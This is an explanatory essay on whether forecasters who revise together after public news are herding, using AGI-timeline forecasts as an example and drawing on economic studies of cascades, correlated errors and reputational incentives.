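# Why forecasters who revise together after public news may not be herding

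## What it means to say that forecasters herd

Forecasters herd when their forecasts move together because they respond to one another and not only to the same evidence. Economists have looked for herding in forecasts of company profits, inflation, economic growth, house building and exchange rates. In all of these, it has been hard to detect because forecasts also move together when forecasters read the same news, even if none of them knows what the others think.

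Suppose that in January five forecasters are asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, will arrive. They answer 2033, 2036, 2040, 2045 and 2055. In February a laboratory publishes results showing that its newest system passes a test that most people expected AI to keep failing for years. By the end of March, their forecasts are 2031, 2033, 2036, 2040 and 2049. Each date is now two to six years earlier, and an onlooker might well conclude that the forecasters copied one another.

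Perhaps they did, but each of the five may instead have read the laboratory's report alone and drawn much the same lesson from it. One may have noticed that a colleague who builds such systems had changed their forecast a lot, and reasoned that the colleague must know something. Another may have thought the result overrated and still revised, so as not to look out of touch. Several of these explanations can be true at once, even of a single person. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, give similar reasons why a sensible investor might follow others: other investors' choices may reveal what they know, a money manager's pay and terms of employment may reward imitation, and some people like to conform.

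### The terms

The examples below follow Mara, the forecaster who gave 2045 in January and 2040 in March.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A stated estimate of something still unknown | In January Mara gives 2045 for AGI |
| Revision | The change between a forecaster's earlier and later forecast of the same thing | In March she gives 2040, a revision of five years |
| Consensus | The average or median of a group's forecasts at a given time | The median of the five January forecasts is 2040; in March it is 2036 |
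| Public signal | Evidence that every forecaster can see | The laboratory's published test result |
| Private signal | Evidence or analysis that only one forecaster has | Mara's own unpublished trials of the system |
| Influence | A revision that comes from seeing another's forecast, whether or not the response is sensible | Mara moves two years after reading a colleague's forecast |
| Herding | Forecasts moving together because forecasters respond to one another and not only to the same evidence | Mara and two others all move towards that colleague's date |
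| Shading | Reporting a forecast closer to the consensus than one's own best estimate | In March Mara believes 2040 and publishes 2038 |
| Anti-herding, or exaggeration | Reporting a forecast further from the consensus than one's own best estimate | In March Mara believes 2040 and publishes 2043 |

The laboratory's result is also a common information shock, meaning new public evidence that reaches many forecasters at about the same time.

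The definition of a revision requires both forecasts to be about the same thing, which is harder to ensure for AGI than for inflation. In *Broad timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty about when AI will transform the world, Toby Ord observes that people use AGI and related terms differently, and that even one person's definition tends to be vague. A forecaster who adopts a stricter definition of AGI after a machine meets her old one may show no revision, even though the news changed her views considerably.

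Shading and anti-herding both need a benchmark, namely the forecast a person would give if she only wanted to be right. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, write it as a weighted average. Let μ be what everybody expects on the public evidence and s the forecaster's private signal. Her best estimate is then

(1 − w)μ + ws,

where the weight w depends on precision, which is one divided by the variance of a signal's error. To get w, divide the precision of the private signal by the sum of the private and public precisions. Say the public evidence points to economic growth of 2%, the private signal to 5%, and the public evidence is twice as precise. The private signal deserves a weight of one third, and the best estimate is 3%. If the consensus stands at 2%, a forecaster who publishes 2.5% is shading, and one who publishes 3.5% is exaggerating.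 In both cases her readers get something other than what she believes.

### Following others can make a forecast better

A forecaster who is influenced by others still reports what she believes. Suppose that Mara's own estimates of AGI dates typically miss by six years and her colleague's by three, that neither leans early or late, and that their errors are unrelated. The colleague's estimate is then four times as precise as hers, so she should give it four fifths of the weight. If she thinks 2045 and the colleague thinks 2035, she should move to 2037, which cuts her typical miss from six years to about 2.7. Although she has moved most of the way to her colleague's date, 2037 is now what she believes.

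Mara might instead weigh everything, including her colleague's view, and believe the answer is 2040, but publish 2037 because she doesn't want to stand apart from the group. The published number is the same, but her readers get a worse forecast than she could have given them.

Honest influence also has a drawback for the group, because a reader who already has the colleague's forecast learns little from Mara's. *Balancing Act* studies company analysts who have poorer access to private information than their better-connected rivals. It finds that herding makes these analysts' forecasts more accurate, but share prices react less to them. In *A Taxonomy of Analyst Forecasting Behavior*, Weibels compares analysts' price targets with the predictions of a machine-learning model and sorts the analysts into types. He finds, by contrast, that those who herd towards the consensus tend to be less accurate.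 He also finds more herding where returns are more uncertain. The link between herding and lower accuracy doesn't by itself show that following others made the forecasts worse, since analysts may follow most where everybody forecasts badly.

People who forecast AGI have tried to distinguish their own estimates from those they take from others by saying where a number comes from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers sample statements. In one, the speaker got a median of 2030 by putting their own numbers into an existing forecasting framework, but hasn't studied it closely enough to vouch for all its assumptions. In another, the speaker adopts the dates of a researcher who seems to have thought hardest about the question. These two people could publish the same year, but the first would have taken only the framework from someone else, while the second would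 have taken the date itself.

A commenter on *Broad timelines* puts the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter says these figures are somewhat closer to their independent view than to the view they hold after taking other experts into account. They report them this way "to avoid deference cascades", in which people defer to forecasts that themselves rest on deference. If those experts make up the consensus, this meets the definition of anti-herding, because the stated numbers are further from the consensus than the commenter's all-things-considered estimate. But the commenter is open about doing this, and it helps readers who want to count independent opinions. A gap between a reported forecast and the forecaster's best estimate is therefore not proof of vanity or careerism.

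### One word, several meanings

Studies of herding define it differently. Devenow and Welch (1996) note that herding is hard to define precisely and that, in its most general form, it could cover any behaviour that is correlated across individuals. By that definition the five AGI forecasters herded, whatever moved them. Raafat, Chater and Frith, writing as psychologists in *Herding in humans*, also require that people's thoughts or behaviour come into line through local interaction, without central coordination. Five people reading the same report in separate rooms would not qualify. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, uses a still narrower definition, in which a herding forecaster puts undue weight on the views of others, in a way that makes the forecast less accurate. Mara's move to 2037 on the strength of a better-informed colleague is herding, or close to it, by Raafat and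 colleagues' definition but not by Clements's.

Other economists define herding by the direction of a bias. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann, who studied forecasts of new house building in Canada, Japan and the United States, speak of herding when forecasts are biased towards the consensus and of anti-herding when they are biased away from it. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters all publish at the same moment, so none of them can see another's forecast. They can still lean too heavily on what everybody already expects, because a forecast far from common opinion might damage their reputation if it turned out wrong. Economists often call this herding as well, although no forecaster has responded to another's forecast. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, avoid some of this confusion by classifying herding, reputation, social learning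 and information cascades separately.

Clements lists twenty studies of macroeconomic and business forecasters. Seven report herding or imitation, nine report anti-herding, and four fit neither heading neatly. He warns that the meaning of these terms changes from study to study, and his notes show how. In one of the seven, Owen Lamont tests whether forecasters scatter more or less as they grow older, which doesn't measure whether they give others too much weight. In another, Stephen McNees shows that forecasters who adjust a statistical model's output by hand sometimes end up closer to their peers, but Clements points out that they may just be adding common knowledge that the model left out. A third finds herding in about half of a sample of interest-rate forecasters, but its method cannot distinguish those who imitated others from those who sensibly used information in the previous consensus.

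Studies of company analysts also reach different conclusions. *Do financial analysts herd?* reports strong evidence of an incentive to herd, based on whether forecasts bunch more tightly when more analysts cover a company. In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) tested whether forecasts above or below the consensus tend to overshoot the actual profit, and found anti-herding. The two tests measure different things, so analysts could in principle produce both results.

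Whether forecasters appear to herd can depend on the test, even with the same forecasts and agreed definitions. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt applied several tests to forecasts of nine currencies up to 2024. A test based on revisions pointed to herding in 86% of cases when they compared each forecaster with the current consensus, but in 44% when they used the previous consensus, which forecasters could certainly have known. Tests based on forecast errors, if anything, pointed towards anti-herding.

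A narrow spread of forecasts is poor evidence by itself, though some researchers would read it as a sign of herding. Marinovic and colleagues show that when private signals are weak, honest forecasters put most of their weight on the public evidence they share, so their forecasts lie close together even if nobody has shaded theirs. The gap between the earliest and latest of the five AGI dates shrinks from 22 years to 18, but that alone doesn't show that the forecasters herded.

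### What would have been different?

Bikhchandani and Sharma define herding by its cause. An investor herds if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it when she learns that they decided against it, or the reverse. They call it "spurious" herding when many investors sell their shares because each is reacting to a jump in interest rates, and "intentional" herding when investors copy others. They add that the two are difficult, and may be impossible, to tell apart in practice because so many things can affect an investment decision. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) raises the same objection to earlier statistical work on trading, which had treated clustered trades as herding although a public announcement could have caused them.

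The same test applies to forecasts, even though they are numbers and investments are yes-or-no choices. The test is to ask what we would observe differently if the forecasters had never seen one another's numbers.

Nothing described so far about the five AGI forecasters can show whether they herded. In one history, they all read the laboratory's report and revise alone. In another, only the forecaster at 2033 reads it and publishes 2031, and the other four move because that forecaster did. Both histories produce the same ten dates. More forecasters would not help, because either history could produce a general shift in a group of any size. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that even an unlimited amount of the same kind of data could not distinguish the two explanations. A researcher needs a further fact that would differ between the two histories. It might be the order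 in which people moved, the eventual errors in their forecasts, what they stood to gain by agreeing, or what a comparable group did when an experimenter hid the other forecasts.

Forecasts reveal expectations more directly than trades do. Bikhchandani and Sharma complain that researchers on financial markets seldom know what investors expected and must guess why they bought. A forecast is a stated expectation, though the forecaster may have shaded it. Asking forecasters directly for their independent views is of limited help. The commenter who tried to report an independent view of AI timelines admits that deference is hard to remove completely, because their opinions grew out of conversations with many people.

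### Where the forecasts come from

Company analysts, most of them at banks and brokerages, publish profit forecasts for the firms they follow. Databases such as I/B/E/S collect these forecasts, which can be checked against the profits the firms later report. Economists have answered the US Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter since 1968, predicting output, inflation and other quantities. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which now runs the survey, identifies each respondent only by a code number. The European Central Bank runs a similar survey for the euro area. Forecasts of AGI come from named individuals, expert surveys and public forecasting websites, and range from a single year to a full probability distribution. Unlike profit or inflation forecasts, they have no agreed outcome against which researchers can check them.

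## How shared news moves independent forecasters together

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a benchmark for how forecasters would revise alone. Forecasters who follow it and never communicate can revise in the same direction, end up with more similar forecasts and later make the same mistakes.

### Revising alone

Before the news, a forecaster's estimate is m, with precision t0. Statisticians call this her prior. She then sees a public signal y with precision ty. As in the earlier example of economic growth, she should weight the two by their precision, provided that her prior uncertainty and the signal's error both follow bell curves and are unrelated. Subtracting m from the weighted average leaves her revision:

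[ty / (t0 + ty)] × (y − m).

The bracket is the weight she gives the news, and y − m is the distance between the news and what she already believed.

Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2040, 2050 and 2060, and then see a test result that would lead someone who knew nothing else to guess 2035. If the result is half as precise as each forecaster's prior, each gives it a weight of one third.

| Prior date | Distance to the signal (years) | Revision (years) | New date |
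|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | −5 | −1.7 | 2038.3 |
| 2050 | −15 | −5 | 2045 |
| 2060 | −25 | −8.3 | 2051.7 |

All three dates move earlier, and the range falls from 20 years to 13.3, even though no forecaster saw another's forecast. The range shrinks because every forecaster moves the same fraction of the way toward the same point. When they all give the news the same weight, the gap between any two of them falls to t0/(t0 + ty) of its former size, which here is two thirds.

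The forecaster at 2040 has moved away from the group's old median of 2050. Had she been drawn towards that median, her forecast would have become later. Her revision is therefore evidence against imitation of the median, but it doesn't rule out imitation of a respected colleague. If 2035 were such a colleague's forecast instead of a test result, and each of the three forecasters thought the colleague's judgement half as precise as their own, all three revisions would be the same.

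Shared news doesn't have to move everyone in the same direction. A fourth forecaster who expected AGI in 2030 would respond to the same result by moving her forecast to a date 1.7 years later. Shared news also doesn't have to bring forecasts closer together. If the forecaster at 2060 is so confident that she gives the news a weight of only one twentieth, she moves by 1.25 years, less than the forecaster at 2040, and the range grows slightly to 20.4 years.

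The five forecasters whose dates moved between January and March also fit the benchmark. They revised by two, three, four, five and six years, in order from the earliest predicted date to the latest. A signal pointing to 2029 reproduces these revisions if the forecaster with the earliest date gives it a weight of one half, the one with the latest date gives it a little under a quarter, and the others fall in between. This is only weak support for the benchmark, because a model that gives each forecaster a separate weight can match any set of revisions that move towards the signal without passing it.

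### How closely revisions should move together

Forecasters also learn things on their own. In the same two months one may finish her own trials of the system while another finds a mistake in his spreadsheet. So write each revision as a common part c, which comes from news that everybody sees, plus a private part u. Assume for now that everybody gives the news the same weight, and that the private parts are unrelated to c and to one another. Over many months, c has variance Vc and u has variance Vu. Each forecaster's revisions then have variance Vc + Vu. Only c links one forecaster's revisions to another's, so their covariance is Vc, and the correlation between them is

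Vc / (Vc + Vu).

If common news typically moves a forecast by four years and private news by two, the variances are 16 and 4, and the correlation between two forecasters' revisions is 16/20, or 0.8. If private news also typically moves a forecast by four years, the correlation is 0.5.

Observers need many occasions to estimate such a correlation. A single test result provides only one value of c, and they see the group shift together only once.

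Even over many occasions, a high correlation between forecasters' revisions doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose two forecasters share no news. Each has private news that typically moves her forecast by four years, and each adds half of the other's private revision to her own. The variance of each forecaster's revisions is 16 + 4 = 20 and the covariance is 8 + 8 = 16, so the correlation is again 0.8. If all the parts of the revisions follow bell curves, the two forecasters' revisions have the same joint distribution as in the shared-news example, and we couldn't distinguish influence from common news however many revisions we observed.

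The examples so far assume that forecasters interpret the news in the same way. Often they don't, and the effect on the correlation depends on how they differ. If each forecaster misreads the report in her own way, the errors act like private news. In the first example, adding such errors with a variance of 12 lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 16/32, or 0.5. If neither forecaster has private news but one gives the public news five times as much weight as the other, her revisions are five times as large, but the correlation is still 1. Two forecasters may also draw opposite conclusions. After a machine passes a hard test, one expects AGI sooner, while the other expects it later because she decides that the test was easier than she had thought and that her earlier signs of progress deserve less weight. Forecasters who read the report at different times will also seem to follow one another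 even if they don't.

Forecasters can also all misread the news in the same way. If they all use the same faulty rule for turning test scores into dates, the rule's error becomes part of c and may make their revisions agree more closely.

### Mistakes that everybody makes at once

Forecasters who rely on the same evidence are surprised by the same events. If the price of oil jumps just after economists have sent in their inflation forecasts, nearly all of those forecasts will be too low. Keane and Runkle, in *Rational Forecasts*, call a forecast rational if the forecaster could not have predicted its error from what they knew at the time. By that definition, forty economists can all make rational forecasts that miss in the same direction in the same quarter.

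A researcher who treats forecasters' errors as independent may find bias where there is none, because one jump in oil prices is counted as a separate mistake by each forecaster. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, used a method that allows errors to be correlated across forecasters and, unlike most earlier researchers, did not reject rationality. If the errors of 30 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty around their average error in a given quarter is almost four times what it would be if the errors were unrelated, so an apparent bias of four standard errors would really be about one.

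Correlated errors were only part of their explanation. They also tested individual forecasts, because averages can mislead about individuals, and compared the forecasts with the first published figures instead of later corrections. They chose professional forecasters, who have an economic reason to state their expectations accurately. In *Are Financial Analysts Forecasts Of Corporate Profits Rational?* (1998), the same two economists studied company analysts. They again failed to reject rationality once they accounted for correlated errors and other complications.

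A test that fails to reject rationality does not prove that forecasters are rational. Neither result shows that the forecasters worked alone, because someone who learns sensibly from a colleague can also make unpredictable errors. But the two studies do show how easily a researcher can mistake a surprise that affected all the forecasters for a failing they have in common.

Davies and Lahiri (1995), in *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data*, separated common shocks from individual errors in the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters from July 1976 to May 1992. The three dimensions are who made the forecast, which year it was for, and how far ahead it was made. An unforeseen event in October changes the error in every earlier forecast of that year's growth, whoever made it, and perhaps in forecasts of the next year's growth too, while one economist's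 arithmetic mistake affects only her own forecasts.

The same idea makes it possible to measure a shock before anybody knows the final growth figure. If many economists revise their forecasts for the same year between September and October, their private reasons for revising mostly cancel in the average, so the average revision is an estimate of the month's common news. Davies and Lahiri measured monthly shocks this way, without depending on later corrections to the official data.

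However, the average reflects whatever the forecasters did together, including any herding. If they had all copied one prominent economist's mistake, that mistake would also look like a common shock.

### How many forecasters are there really?

Shared errors limit how much a reader gains from consulting more forecasters. Suppose that n forecasters make errors of equal variance V, with a correlation of r between any two of them. The error of their average then has variance

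(V / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With k forecasters whose errors are unrelated, it would be V/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters to which the group is equivalent:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Thirty forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 count as 30/(1 + 29r), or about 1.9, independent forecasters. Adding many more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

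| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters count as | 30 count as | 1,000 count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and described them as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, repeat Clemen and Winkler's conclusion that one more expert usually adds very little when her views correlate with those of the existing experts.

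The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of forecasters, which no real group will satisfy. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) show in *On the Wisdom of Crowds* that this matters less than it might seem. They studied averages of different numbers of forecasters from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that how accuracy improves with group size depends only on the errors' average dispersion and their average dependence on one another. The gains shrink quickly as the group grows.

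Correlated errors are also normal. Armstrong, in *Combining Forecasts*, writes that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly. Copying is one possible reason. Shared information is another, and Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studies experts whose opinions depend on one another because of it.

How strong a correlation can shared information produce by itself? Suppose that each forecaster weights public evidence of precision p and a private signal of precision s as she should. The part of her error that comes from the public evidence has variance p/(p + s)², and every other forecaster who uses the same evidence shares it. The part that comes from her private signal has variance s/(p + s)² and is hers alone. The correlation between two such forecasters' errors is the shared variance divided by the total, or

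p / (p + s).

The correlation between any two forecasters' errors equals the weight each gives the public evidence. In the earlier growth example that weight is two thirds, so thirty honest forecasters who never speak to one another count as only about 1.5 forecasters with independent errors.

That figure applies to a simple average of their forecasts, which counts the same public evidence thirty times, but together the thirty forecasters know much more than that average shows. A reader who knew what the public evidence implied, and how much weight the forecasters gave it, could subtract its contribution from the average and recover the combined information in the thirty private signals. Counting the public evidence once and each private signal once would give an estimate nearly 11 times as precise as a single forecast. Readers of AGI forecasts seldom know what the public evidence implied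 or how much weight it received, so they usually have to rely on the average.

Even if the three forecasters at 2040, 2050 and 2060 never spoke to one another, their agreement that AGI is closer isn't three independent confirmations. If researchers later discovered that the laboratory's system had seen the test questions during training, all three revisions would lose their basis at once. Anyone who had treated the revisions as separate evidence would have counted one faulty test result three times.

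### When errors are much larger than disagreement

Some researchers have taken shared errors as proof of copying. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, examined forecasts of company earnings from 1987 to 2004. For each market, they divided the average forecast's typical error by the typical disagreement among analysts, and called the result the herding ratio.

| Companies | Number of companies | Average number of analysts per company | Herding ratio |
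|---|---|---|---|
| US, in the S&P index | 491 | 16.4 | about 10 |
| US, all in the sample | 1,663 | 10.7 | about 40 |
| Japan | 402 | 8.7 | about 20 |
| UK | 302 | 10.1 | about 20 |
| European Union | 445 | 17.3 | about 7 |

They also summarise these results as errors three to ten times as large as disagreement, which is hard to reconcile with ratios of 20 and 40. Either way, analysts' forecasts were much closer to one another than to the outcome.

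Guedj and Bouchaud considered whether competent analysts converge simply because they all use the same information, but rejected this explanation because the forecast errors were so large. They reasoned that if the information was too ambiguous to permit an accurate forecast, independent analysts should have disagreed about as much as they erred. They concluded that a much smaller disagreement "can only be explained by a copy-cat mechanism".

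Ambiguous information makes analysts disagree, but they can also err because information is missing, and an event that none of them foresees doesn't make their forecasts differ. Suppose that 16 analysts forecast a company's profit without seeing one another's work, and that their private errors are typically 1 cent per share. After they publish, a fire closes the company's main factory. Unforeseen events like this typically move the company's profit by 10 cents per share in either direction. The analysts' forecasts differ by about 1 cent, but their average misses by about 10 cents. The herding ratio is therefore 10, the same as for the S&P companies, even though none of the analysts copied another.

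In symbols, let Vc now be the variance of the unforeseen shock and Vu that of each analyst's private error. The squared herding ratio is approximately

(Vc + Vu/n) / Vu.

The ratio grows without limit as the common shock grows. The formula also shows that Guedj and Bouchaud chose a strange benchmark when they expected a ratio near 1 from rational analysts. If the errors of 16 analysts were unrelated, their average forecast would miss by a quarter as much as a typical analyst's, and the ratio would be about 0.25. A ratio of 1 already requires a correlation of about one half between the errors.

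Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, nevertheless accepted the inference. They built a computer simulation in which each forecaster learns from experience whether to trust private information or to average the forecasts of a group of peers. When private information was spread most unevenly, the simulated ratio rose to about 5, which they considered close to the real figures. So herding can produce a high ratio, but their model has no unforeseen shock that affects everyone's forecast, so it can't show that herding explains the real figures better than such a shock would.

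Guedj and Bouchaud also found that errors remained large even shortly before companies announced their results. This is harder to explain by later surprises, because little time was left for anything to happen. Companies can still surprise everybody at that stage, for instance by writing off a failed investment. The way the researchers averaged may matter too. They squared the errors before averaging them over companies, so a few enormous misses can dominate the result, but they seem to have averaged the disagreements directly. Suppose the analysts covering each of 100 companies disagree by 1 cent, and the average forecast misses by 1 cent at 99 companies and by a dollar at the last. This method gives a herding ratio of about 10 for the group, although the ratio is 1 at 99 of the companies.

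Guedj and Bouchaud also found evidence of common shocks. Forecast errors for 324 S&P companies between 1990 and 2003 were correlated across companies and clustered by industry. Large correlated errors appeared in finance, communications, industrial companies and makers of cyclical consumer goods, whose sales rise and fall with the economy. Errors for food, drink and similar companies, where demand is steadier, seemed unrelated to the rest. One would expect this pattern if a recession or a change in interest rates surprised everyone who followed the affected industries. The evidence isn't decisive, because analysts who cover the same industry may also copy one another's view of it.

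## What information cascades and reputational herding predict

Shared news alone can lead forecasters to revise together and make the same mistakes, so evidence of copying has to be something that shared news would not produce. The evidence to look for depends on why forecasters copy. Economists have modelled two motives in detail, learning from others and protecting one's reputation. Some of these models predict that forecasters will avoid the consensus instead of joining it.

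### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their own signals. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if nobody cares about fitting in.

In their model, people choose in turn whether to adopt or reject something. The same reasoning works for a yes-or-no forecast. Suppose forecasters say one after another whether AGI will arrive before 2040, and the public evidence makes yes and no equally likely. Each forecaster also has a private signal that is right two times in three, and hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. Anyone who finds yes and no equally likely tosses a coin. Suppose the true answer is yes.

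Ann answers first and follows her signal, so she says yes with probability 2/3. Ben can work out her signal from her answer. If his signal agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it conflicts, the two signals cancel and he tosses the coin. After Ann says yes, Ben says yes with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. After she says no, he says no with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

| First two answers | Probability | Result |
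|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 | A correct cascade begins |
| Both no | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | A wrong cascade begins |
| One of each | 2/9 | No cascade yet |

Carla answers next. If Ann and Ben both said yes, the odds are 5 to 2 in favour of yes, because two yes answers have a probability of 5/9 when yes is true and 2/9 when it is false. If Carla's private signal points to no, the odds halve to 5 to 4, but she still thinks yes more likely and says yes. Since she would have said yes whatever her signal, Dev learns nothing from her answer. He faces the same odds of 5 to 2 and says yes too, as does everyone after him.

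If Ann and Ben disagree, their answers cancel out and Carla is in the position Ann was in. The probability that no cascade has begun after ten answers is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,800. A cascade is correct with probability 5/7 and wrong with probability 2/7.

A long run of identical answers is therefore right about 71% of the time, hardly better than the 67% Ann could manage alone. If 101 such forecasters instead published their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The cascade is less accurate even though nobody in it is shading their answer.

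Who speaks first also matters. If Ann speaks first and her signal is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, Ben follows her even when his own signal disagrees. Everyone after him does the same, so the whole cascade depends on Ann's signal alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone after Ben would be better off if Ann's signal were slightly less reliable than theirs, because Ben would then use his own signal and they could learn from it. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect the best-informed person to speak first in practice, since she has the least to gain from waiting to hear the others.

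### Numbers reveal more than yes or no

Cascades arise easily in this model because a yes-or-no forecast conveys little information. If the forecasters state probabilities instead, Ann, whose signal points to yes, says 67%. Ben then says 80% if his signal points to yes and 50% if it points to no. Carla can infer his signal from his number, and Dev can infer hers in the same way. The forecasters still influence one another, but no signal is lost, and their forecasts approach the truth as more people speak. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that people who choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the correct one. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, likewise distinguishes a cascade from herd behaviour, and adds the idea of a partial cascade.

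People can herd on a wrong choice even when they choose from a continuous range. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently showed that people who watch earlier decisions will do what others are doing instead of using their own information, and that the result is inefficient. In his model, only the exactly right choice is rewarded, so someone who doubts the popular choice gains nothing by moving a little way from it.

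Rounding can also hide a signal. Suppose Mara would forecast 2036.0 from other people's forecasts alone, but her own trials of a new system move her to 2036.3. If she rounds to a whole year, she publishes 2036, and readers can't see that her trials changed her forecast. Even if she published 2036.3, readers could infer her signal only if they knew how much weight she gave to everything else.

A cascade like Carla and Dev's is therefore unlikely among forecasters who publish full probability distributions and explain their reasoning. It is more likely when people reveal only whether they think AGI is near or far off.

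### Why a cascade can end suddenly

Now suppose that Ann and Ben both said no and fifty more forecasters followed them, although the true answer is still yes. The odds in favour of no are only 5 to 2, the same as after Ben's answer. A laboratory then publishes a test result that points to yes. Tests of this kind are right 60% of the time, so the result is less reliable than any one forecaster's private signal, but it cuts the odds in favour of no to 5 to 3.

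That is enough to end the cascade. A follower whose private signal points to yes now finds yes more likely, at 6 to 5, while one whose signal points to no stays with no. About two thirds of the followers have signals that point to yes, so if all 50 reconsider at once, about 33 switch from no to yes after one weak piece of news. They switch because they have stopped copying and begun to use the private signals they already had, though an onlooker might well call this herding.

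Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public signal can end a cascade, however many people have joined it, even if the signal is less informative than one person's private signal. Independent forecasters should change their beliefs only slightly after weak news, so a large shift may mean that a cascade has broken. But independent forecasters who were all close to 50% can also flip their yes-or-no answers together after weak news. A large shift is therefore useful evidence only if an observer can judge how strong the news was and how firmly people held their earlier views.

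Bikhchandani and colleagues give a real example of what may have been a wrong cascade that corrected itself. In a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers, the share who planted a new hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. But villagers who all eat the same corn have received a common information shock, which could explain the reversal without any cascade.

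Repeated public news makes wrong cascades much rarer. In one calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues, each of 1,000 people receives a private signal that is right 75% of the time. The probability of ending in the correct cascade is 81% without public news, 86% with an average of one public signal, and 98% with an average of ten. An announcement made before anyone has chosen is less certain to help. If it is noisy, it can leave later people worse off by making the first person's choice less informative.

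### When agreement looks like ability

Carla and Dev follow others because they want to be right. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore their own information because they worry about their reputations. This can be rational for the managers, although it is wasteful for society.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, restate the model and test its assumptions. In a version with two company analysts, Lena and Omar forecast whether a company's profit will rise or fall, and the public evidence makes the two equally likely. Each analyst is equally likely to be able or weak, and neither the analysts nor their evaluators know which. An able analyst's signal is right 80% of the time, and a weak analyst's is right 50% of the time. If Lena and Omar are both able, they always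 receive the same signal, even when it is wrong, whereas a weak analyst's mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's.

Lena publishes first, and Omar sees her forecast before he publishes his own. Once the profit is known, evaluators ask how likely it is that Omar is able. If they take both forecasts as honest, Bayes' rule gives these answers:

| | Omar is right | Omar is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lena made the same forecast | 65% | 46% |
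| Lena made the opposite forecast | 53% | 13% |

Omar started at 50%. Being wrong together with Lena lowers that by four percentage points, while being wrong alone lowers it by 37. Even being right alone leaves him with a lower percentage than being right together, because two able analysts would never have disagreed.

Suppose Lena forecasts a rise and Omar's signal points to a fall. Their signals cancel out, so he thinks each outcome is equally likely. Evaluators will on average give him a 33% chance of being an able forecaster if he contradicts her, and about 56% if he copies her. He would copy her even if different public evidence made him think her forecast had only a 45% chance of being right.

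Once evaluators also work out that Omar will copy Lena whatever he has seen, they learn nothing about him from his forecast and keep their estimate of him at 50%. Contradicting her would still lower it to 33%, so he keeps copying even though it no longer improves his reputation, and investors never learn what his signal was.

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this kind of herding usually doesn't require able people's errors to be correlated, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. If the errors are unrelated, Omar's reputation depends only on whether he is right, so he forecasts whatever he thinks more likely. When his signal and Lena's cancel out and the public evidence is evenly balanced, he has no reason to prefer either forecast, which is why the original model seemed to need the correlation. But if the public evidence puts the chance of a rise at 55% and Lena forecasts a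 rise, Omar will forecast one too, whatever his signal.

That is also what Carla would have done in his place. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the two theories predict the same behaviour in this special case, though from different motives. A researcher who saw only the sequence of forecasts couldn't tell whether Omar cared about the truth or about his career.

### Forecasters who know how good they are

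Omar copies Lena partly because he doesn't know whether he is able. Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier studied the case where people have some idea of their own ability. In the example with correlated signals, their formula implies that Omar will copy Lena every time only if he privately thinks his chance of being able is below two thirds. Above that, he is confident enough to risk disagreeing with her.

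Brett Trueman's *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (1994) deals with company analysts who have such private knowledge. Analysts with better information have more reason to depart from what everybody expects, so an extreme forecast can signal ability. This gives analysts a motive to set themselves apart.

Ottaviani and Sørensen illustrate the idea with a model of forecasters who know how good they are. Suppose half of all analysts are able and always right, and the other half know their signals are worthless. The public evidence puts the chance of a rise in profit at 60%. Able analysts report what they see. If every weak analyst forecast a rise, anyone who forecast a fall would have to be able, so weak analysts would be tempted to forecast a fall. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy, 80% of weak analysts forecast a rise and 20% forecast a fall. Evaluators then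 put the chance that an analyst is able at 83% after a correct forecast of a fall, but only 56% after a correct forecast of a rise.

All the weak analysts believe a rise is more likely, but a fifth of them forecast a fall to look skilled. Their concern for reputation has therefore produced anti-herding.

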